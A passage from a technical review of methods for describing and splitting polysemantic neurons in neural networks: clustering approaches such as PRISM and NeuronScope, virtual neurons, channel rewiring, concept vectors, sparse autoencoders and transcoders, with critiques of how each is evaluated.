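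*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* claims that PRISM is superior based on the best of its five descriptions, whereas the other methods have only one attempt. Even random descriptions reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts, about the same as Bills and colleagues' single real description. PRISM's descriptions contain information about the neurons, since they score well above random ones on both measures. But its average description is no better than Bills and colleagues' in GPT-2 XL, and in Llama it scores below all the alternatives and close to chance. The average is a harsh test, though, because some of a neuron's concepts may activate it less than others.

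In the same study, using more clusters improved the best description but worsened the average one. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between capturing fine-grained patterns and splitting coherent ones, but picking the best of more descriptions would raise the top score anyway.

They also sampled excerpts from other parts of the activation range. Descriptions based on the top quarter of excerpts scored as well as those based on the top 1 percent, while descriptions based on the bottom quarter scored no better than descriptions of random sentences. Weak activations may still be meaningful, because the test measures whether a description produces higher activations than random text does. An accurate description of text that activates the neuron weakly would fail it.

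Another difficulty is that PRISM embeds whole excerpts, although a neuron may respond to a single word in them. If a neuron fires on the word "a", its excerpts could come from recipes, legal documents and sports reports, and k-means would tend to group them by topic. Marking the activating tokens may help Gemini identify the shared word, but only after the clusters have been formed. This may affect one of the paper's main examples, a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles such as "a". These could be separate concepts, or they could partly reflect different contexts for the same few words.

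The human check of the polysemanticity score covered only six units. One of the paper's authors, who could not see PRISM's descriptions, labeled each unit's clusters and rated how much the labels differed. These ratings agreed well with the automatic scores. The automatic scores showed no consistent trend across layers, whereas Gupta and Kumar report a rise with depth in ResNet-50.

### NeuronScope: clustering the explanations

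*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters sentences about the neuron instead of the texts that activate it. GPT-4o first writes explanations of the texts that most activate a neuron, then splits the explanations into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then group similar conditions. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and needs a minimum cluster size, here two sentences, but no preset number of clusters. The sentence nearest each cluster's center represents that cluster.

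In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites each representative sentence for up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per round. The method keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score, a measure that Bills and colleagues introduced. To compute it, another language model predicts the activations from each candidate.

Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The table gives the range across the four layers.

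| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The only baseline with scores is NeuronScope without rewriting, so the experiment shows that rewriting helps, but not that splitting a neuron's explanation into several does. The comparison with Transluce's method consists of sample descriptions for a few neurons, without scores. The gain from rewriting may also come partly from selecting the best of up to 40 candidates, if the texts used to choose among them also provided the final score.

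Another weakness of the scoring method is that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. They also worked on PRISM, which avoids this problem by measuring the neuron's activations directly.

The sample descriptions suggest that NeuronScope's clusters may not be separate concepts. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, Transluce's method describes names of US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, in contexts that suggest a place or an institution. NeuronScope gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Each includes the one before it, so they look like three guesses at how broad one concept is. The number of explanations per neuron may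 therefore depend more on how GPT-4o words its guesses than on how many concepts activate the neuron.

Liu and colleagues' method clusters sentences and never assigns the activating texts to explanations, so it also does not show how much of the neuron's activity each explanation covers. PRISM can at least count the excerpts in each cluster.

### The embedding decides what counts as different

CLIP and text-embedding models group inputs by similarities learned for their own tasks, which may not match what the neuron responds to. CLIP would probably put the cradles, buses and fire escapes that activate Mu and Andreas's vertical-rail unit in separate clusters, which would make the unit look polysemantic. Similarly, a text embedding would tend to separate the two senses of "bank" even if the neuron responds to the word itself.

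*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) multiplies each number entering the neuron by the neuron's weight on it and uses the list of products as the embedding, so it needs no outside model. The similarity between two texts therefore depends on the neuron. For example, two texts that produce the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5 before weighting. For a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0), the products are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a similarity of 0, because a different input activates the neuron in each text. For a neuron with weights (0, 0, 1), both lists of products are (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 1.

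Compared with using the inputs alone, this reduced the typical distance within clusters in GPT-2 Small from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. The two sets of distances come from different spaces, so the cleaner clusters aren't necessarily more accurate. *DUNE* (2026) also clusters by which units in the previous layer activated the neuron, as a first step toward splitting it into several units.

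These embeddings stay closer to the network's computation, but they can separate inputs that people would consider the same. If one group of earlier units detects dogs facing left and another detects dogs facing right, a dog-head neuron will have two clusters. Whether it has one meaning or two depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria now in use, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another. The dog-head neuron has a short description but would fail a test that requires a single route through the network.

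### How the methods set the number of clusters

| Method | What it clusters | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | images | 10 |
| Polysemanticity Index | image patches | 2 to 5, by silhouette |
| PRISM | text excerpts | 5 |
| Foote | neuron's weighted inputs | set by a distance threshold |
| *DUNE* | contributions of earlier units | set by density |
| NeuronScope | sentences of explanation | set by density |

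The first three methods always return at least two clusters, even for a neuron that responds only to dog faces, so the analyst must decide whether the clusters differ enough to count as separate concepts. A fixed number of clusters can also be too small. *PURE* (2024) divides every neuron's images into two clusters, which is a bad fit for one of its own examples, neuron 1177, because that neuron seems to have three meanings. Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue in *SPICE* that preset numbers make a method less general and harder to scale, so they determine the number for each neuron automatically.

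Automatic methods replace the preset number of clusters with other settings. Foote merges clusters until they are more than a chosen distance apart. One neuron in GPT-2 Small has six clusters at his threshold of 0.5, but two of them concern numbers of events, and a higher threshold would merge them. His method also produces a tree that shows the order in which clusters merge. The tree is more informative than a count because it shows which meanings are close and which are unrelated.

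The sample of inputs also affects which concepts clustering can find. In another of Foote's neurons, examples of the main behavior outnumbered those of a second behavior by almost 50 to 1. He used up to 100 examples per neuron, so the second cluster may have contained only about two. With the 50 patches that the Polysemanticity Index uses, a behavior this rare would appear about once on average and could not form a cluster. A cluster's size depends on both how common the concept is in the data and how strongly the neuron responds to it.

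### Clusters do not show how concepts combine

The four neurons that combine "striped" and "dog" illustrate what even perfect clustering leaves unknown. Suppose each concept is fully present in 5 percent of 100,000 pictures, independently of the other. Then about 250 pictures show striped dogs, about 4,750 show only stripes, and about 4,750 show only dogs. The table gives the 50 pictures that activate each neuron most, with ties broken at random.

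| Neuron | 50 most activating pictures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | striped dogs | striped dogs |
| AND | striped dogs | striped dogs |
| OR | about half striped things and half dogs, with one or two striped dogs | striped things; dogs |
| XOR | about half striped things and half dogs | striped things; dogs |

The sum and AND neurons have the same clusters, although the sum neuron also responds to either concept alone. Sampling weaker activations, as PRISM does to some extent, could reveal this difference. It would not separate the OR and XOR neurons, which differ only in their response to striped dogs. One or two striped dogs among the OR neuron's pictures are too few to form a cluster, and their absence from the XOR neuron's pictures could easily be chance. An analyst can discover that stripes and dogs cancel each other out only by examining pictures that do not activate the XOR neuron.

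Clustering is therefore most useful for choosing which concepts to cross in a two-factor test. For neuron 4e:55, these could be cat faces and the fronts of cars. An analyst could place both in the neuron's receptive field and measure their interaction, whereas patch swaps always replace one patch with another.

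## Splitting the neuron or replacing it as the unit of analysis

When a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, some researchers split it into parts that each respond to one concept. Others look for directions in the whole layer's activation space that match concepts better than single neurons do.

### Virtual neurons

*PURE* splits a neuron according to the earlier units that activate it. The method assumes that each concept reaches the neuron through its own circuit, a set of connected units that performs one task. To find the circuits, it estimates how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the neuron's activation *n*. For a unit with activation *a*ᵢ, the contribution is

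*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂*n*/∂*a*ᵢ.

For a ReLU neuron that receives its input directly from these units, this is each unit's activation times the neuron's weight on it, the same product that Foote clusters. The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and list the contributions of all the earlier units for each image.
2. Divide the lists into two clusters with k-means. The center of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron".
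3. For a new image, compute the list of contributions and find the nearest center. That virtual neuron takes over the neuron's activation, and the other one stays silent.

In ResNet image classifiers, this separated one neuron's responses to mazes from its responses to hairy dogs, and another's responses to lipstick from its responses to boars. Some splits were finer, such as separating white spots on dark round objects from white spots on bird wings.

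PURE measures the gain from splitting a neuron by the distances between CLIP embeddings of the image patches. Its clusters were tighter and further apart than clusters based on the whole layer's activations, and almost as well separated as clusters of the patches' embeddings in DINOv2, another vision model. Whole-layer activations do worse because they reflect everything in the image. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also varied with unrelated airplanes and boats. CLIP distances are a proxy for human judgment, and PURE leaves tests with people or in controlled settings to future work.

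The method assigns each image to only one virtual neuron, so it cannot properly handle an image that contains two concepts. Suppose a neuron adds the activations of a stripe unit and a dog unit, and the 100 images show stripes or a dog but never both. The two centers are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). An image of a striped dog has contributions (1, 1), which are equally far from both centers, so the method arbitrarily assigns its whole activation of 2 to either the "striped" or the "dog" virtual neuron.

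### Rewiring a channel

A virtual neuron exists only in the analysis, so researchers cannot apply tools such as feature visualization to it directly. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) change the network itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They look for channels that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two classes. For each class, they then list the average contribution that each channel in the previous layer makes to the selected channel. Two similar classes, such as two dog breeds, would probably have similar lists. If the lists have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the classes activate the channel by different routes, and the method counts it as polysemantic.

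The next step replaces the channel with three. Let *e*₁ be the input from earlier channels that matter mainly for the first class, *e*₂ the input from those that matter mainly for the second, and *s* the rest. The new channels compute

*c*₁ = *e*₁ + *s*, *c*₂ = *e*₂ + *s*, *c*₃ = *s*.

The network adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *s*, the original input. The split therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

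In ResNet-50, channel 1660 contributed to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and the two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. Feature visualization still showed faint cauliflower patterns for the clock channel, perhaps because of the shared input *s*.

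The table shows the average over all polysemantic channels in the second-to-last layer, as a percentage of the original channel's activation on images the researchers did not use for the split.

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the table's −9 and −21. The table is more plausible, because the first two channels minus the third should equal 100 percent of the original. The table's rows come to 105 and 104, while the text's figures would give 93 and 116.

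The two classes separate cleanly in these results, but the evaluation covers only those two. A split channel could still respond to several concepts in images of other classes. The search also relies on class labels, so it would miss a channel that responds to two unrelated things within one class.

The negative values in the table suggest that the split happens before the ReLU. At that point even the AND neuron only adds its inputs, so it would split into a stripe part and a dog part, just like the sum neuron. An analyst who looked only at the parts might conclude that the two neurons work the same way. Since the rewired network is exact, the analyst can also see the threshold and the ReLU, which together with the parts describe how the neuron combines its inputs. This is closer to a decomposition of the neuron's function than a list of clusters is, provided that each part corresponds to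 one concept.

### Concept vectors from a neuron's clusters

Clustering can also replace the neuron as the unit of analysis with directions in activation space. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) start from the 100 images that activate a neuron most and cluster them by the activations of its whole layer. A distance threshold determines the number of clusters. They then discard outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, average the layer's activations over each remaining cluster, and scale the average to length one. Each resulting direction is like a CAV, except that nobody has to choose the concept beforehand.

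In a 2,048-channel layer of the image classifier InceptionV3, neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced a vector for each. It dropped a third cluster, of net-like patterns, because the cluster had too few images. Neuron 16 responded to elliptical shapes and received a single vector. Neuron 1 received one vector for general underwater scenes and another for scuba divers, but a higher threshold merged the two.

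Eight people, three of them experts, judged vectors from the first eight neurons. They always identified the one image that belonged to a different vector, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 percent of the time. The images along each vector therefore have a recognizable theme. The study doesn't test whether the network uses these vectors.

The vectors also contain more than their concepts. Activations in this layer are never negative, so the average activations for almost any two sets of images point partly in the same direction. A pattern CAV removes much of this shared component by subtracting the average activation for other images, but O'Mahony and colleagues skip this step.

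The apple vector describes how all 2,048 channels respond to the apple pictures, and only one of its coordinates comes from neuron 35. An analyst can learn from the two vectors that neuron 35 helps represent apples and sports scenes, but not how it would respond to a picture containing both.

### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions for a whole layer at once, without starting from any neuron. As Barez and colleagues describe it, an SAE has two parts. An encoder turns the layer's activations **h** into a longer list of feature strengths **z**, most of them zero, and a decoder turns **z** back into an approximation of **h**:

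**z** = ReLU(*W***h** + **b**), **ĥ** = *D***z**.

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, so the SAE learns to describe each input with only a few of them. The SAE could also lower the second term by making every *z*ᵢ small and every column of *D* long, so training usually fixes the columns' length at one. People or language models then name the features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, as they do for neurons.

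Hesse and colleagues object that an SAE only approximates the network and does not explain individual neurons. The second objection is slightly too strong, because row *j* of the decoder expresses neuron *j*'s activation as a weighted sum of features:

*h*ⱼ ≈ Σ *D*ⱼᵢ *z*ᵢ.

If the row for a cat-and-car neuron has 0.7 for "cat face" and 0.6 for "car front", a cat face of strength 2 contributes 1.4 to the neuron's activation. This is similar to Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums, but uses learned features instead of listed concepts.

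However, the equation does not explain how the neuron computes its activation. The encoder calculates the features from the layer's activations, including that of neuron *j* itself, so they cannot be the neuron's inputs. The sum also has no interaction terms, so the SAE would need a separate feature for striped dogs to represent the AND neuron. The neuron's row would then contain one large number, for "striped dog", and would not show how the network combined stripes with dogs. Finally, training minimizes the error over the whole layer, so if a neuron accounts for 0.1 percent of the layer's variance, the SAE can reconstruct it poorly with almost no increase in total error.

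Transcoders model the computation more closely. Most neurons studied in language models are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features in place of the neurons. But it still describes the block as a whole rather than any one neuron.

### Learned features can be mixed too

An analyst who replaces neurons with SAE features still has to find out what each feature responds to and what it does. Testing one concept at a time can also mislead for these features. One cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. If an SAE has features for "dog" and "striped dog", the "dog" feature may not fire for striped dogs. Its activation would then be 1 for a dog without stripes and 0 for a striped dog, stripes alone or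 neither concept. This is an interaction of −1 between "dog" and "stripes", which a test for "dog" alone would not reveal.

A feature can also respond to unrelated concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied how the language model Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In one layer, three neurons were active, and none of them responded only to "red":

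- Neuron 5039 also responded to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responded to many color words.
- Neuron 10102 responded to similar-sounding words, such as "ted" and "teddy".

In a publicly available transcoder, the feature that corresponded to neuron 5039 had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". This feature would pass a one-concept test for "red", which would not reveal its other meaning. But a transcoder that the researchers trained themselves had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Their weights were roughly combinations of a few neurons, with 5039 and 7405 contributing most. Whether a learned feature separates the concepts can therefore depend on the transcoder. The evidence covers one word in one model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

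*From Isolation to Entanglement*, from December 2025, studies the problem more systematically. The researchers generated sentences labeled with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news or science). They trained SAEs on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for 382,459 sentences. They also varied how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training sentences.

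The features looked well separated in what they predicted. Most were informative about only one concept, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. The researchers then steered the models by setting the feature most correlated with each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data. They measured the effect with classifiers that identify the concepts from the model's final layer. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the total size of the effects on the values of the other three concepts. The table gives average selectivity for training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

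| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as described above) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE (learns from differences between inputs) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. But that total covers seven to nine other values. At a selectivity of 0.5 with eight other values, the average side effect is a quarter of the intended effect. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, which could account for some of the side effects.

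When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (*R*² between 0.98 and 1.00), so measuring the features one at a time was enough to predict their joint effect in this experiment. Measuring only the concept named in a feature's label would have been a mistake. The additivity applies to the features' effects on the model's later representation of the concepts, so it does not show how concepts in the input combine to activate a feature.

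### Editing a unit on the strength of one label

People often label a unit because they want to change it. They may ablate it by setting its activation to zero or to its average, or steer it by raising or lowering the activation. Either change affects everything the unit does. If an analyst labels neuron 4e:55 "cat face" and sets its activation to zero to weaken a classifier's response to cats, the neuron also stops helping the classifier recognize cars. Testing the edited network only on cats would not reveal this.

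The effect of ablating a neuron also depends on how it combines concepts. An analyst who ablates the AND neuron because it is labeled "striped" will see no change on striped shirts, where the neuron was already inactive, and a large change on striped dogs. Ablating the XOR neuron removes the response to stripes alone but changes nothing for striped dogs. Splitting a channel before the ReLU could allow a more targeted edit, such as removing the clock part and keeping the cauliflower part. However, Hesse and colleagues measured the activations of the new channels, not the effects of such edits.

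In an early test in 2023, Huang and colleagues examined whether GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL could guide interventions, and the results were poor. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations.

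On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen ones, though neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by correlation produced 80 percent of the effect. Since other ways of choosing neurons worked, the descriptions were a large part of the problem. But the effective groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causes.

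That conclusion was too general, because later work found single neurons with large effects in newer models. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found a "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by working out which words each neuron's weights promote. With that neuron's activation held at a fixed value, the chat version always talked about dogs when asked about its favorite animal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked the same chat model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling one neuron's activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from Austin to Texas.

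These experiments show that a single neuron can matter a great deal to a concept, but not that it matters to nothing else. For the capital neuron, Arora and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. To learn what else the neuron does, they would have to steer it on unrelated text.

### Whether neurons are worth explaining

One argument for replacing the neuron as the unit of analysis starts from superposition, which forces at least some neurons to have mixed selectivity. Describing a network by directions in activation space should then be simpler than describing it by neurons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have found many features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not prove superposition, because such methods can find interpretable features without it.

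The activation function gives the neurons' axes a special role in an MLP's hidden layer. No operation singles out individual axes in the residual stream, the running sum through which a language model's blocks pass information to one another, so there is little reason to expect one of its coordinates to have a meaning of its own.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons neglected this difference by comparing SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP's output, where the network has already mixed the neurons together, instead of with the neurons' own activations. They ran a new comparison on sentences in which the Llama 3.1 8B base model must choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "The parents are" or "The parent is". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when all the others are fixed at their average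 activation.

Using neurons instead of output coordinates made the necessary set about a hundred times smaller. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's influence then closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. Using neurons also introduces no approximation error, because they are part of the model itself.

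This is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing a particular behavior, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The test sentences follow a few templates, so a neuron that helps with verb agreement may have other roles that those sentences don't involve. One would also expect small circuits from polysemantic neurons whose concepts rarely occur together. For the question about Dallas, the researchers had to select 23 neurons by hand from the 257 their method found, and they concede that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

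Shabalin and Piotrowski ask what transcoders add to neurons. They define a "neuron feature" as a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In transcoders for four sizes of Gemma 3, neuron features were 6 to 37 percent of the features in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, but they fired so often that they made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations there. They were much rarer in early layers.

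The neuron features were also more reproducible. When the researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared both times, and about half of these were neuron features. With 32,000 features, nearly 10,000 appeared both times, and more than three quarters of those were neuron features. If a feature disappears when the training is repeated, it is doubtful that the model itself uses it.

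For one layer, the researchers also compared the derivatives of the transcoder and the original MLP, which measure how each one's output responds to small changes in its input. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. TCAV relies on such derivatives, so a concept's sensitivity computed through a transcoder could differ considerably from its sensitivity in the original model.

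The same study also supports the case for learned features. The researchers tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's activating examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from a wider range. Transcoder features also captured much more specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching unit of each kind and checked the text that activated it most. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 76 percent of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

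The simplest way to split a neuron is to treat its positive and negative activations as separate units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend. Neurons in these models can have negative activations, and the two signs correspond to different input directions. This split would fully separate the two features in *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂ whenever only one is present, but it would not separate "red" from "transparent" in neuron 5039, since both make the activation positive.

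Some proposals combine the two kinds of unit. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations into groups of neurons, which were about as interpretable as SAE features and better for steering. The same neurons contributed to several groups, so this method doesn't assign each neuron to a single concept either.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a transcoder that gives each neuron 16 features for positive activations and 16 for negative ones, which can fire only when the neuron is strongly active in that direction. This splits neurons as PURE does, but up to four of a neuron's features can be active at once, so an input with two concepts need not be assigned to only one part. The restriction raised the share of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to explain from 19.5 to 22.1 percent, a fairly small increase. The features still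 rarely account for everything a neuron does, because some of its activations do not seem to fit any theme.
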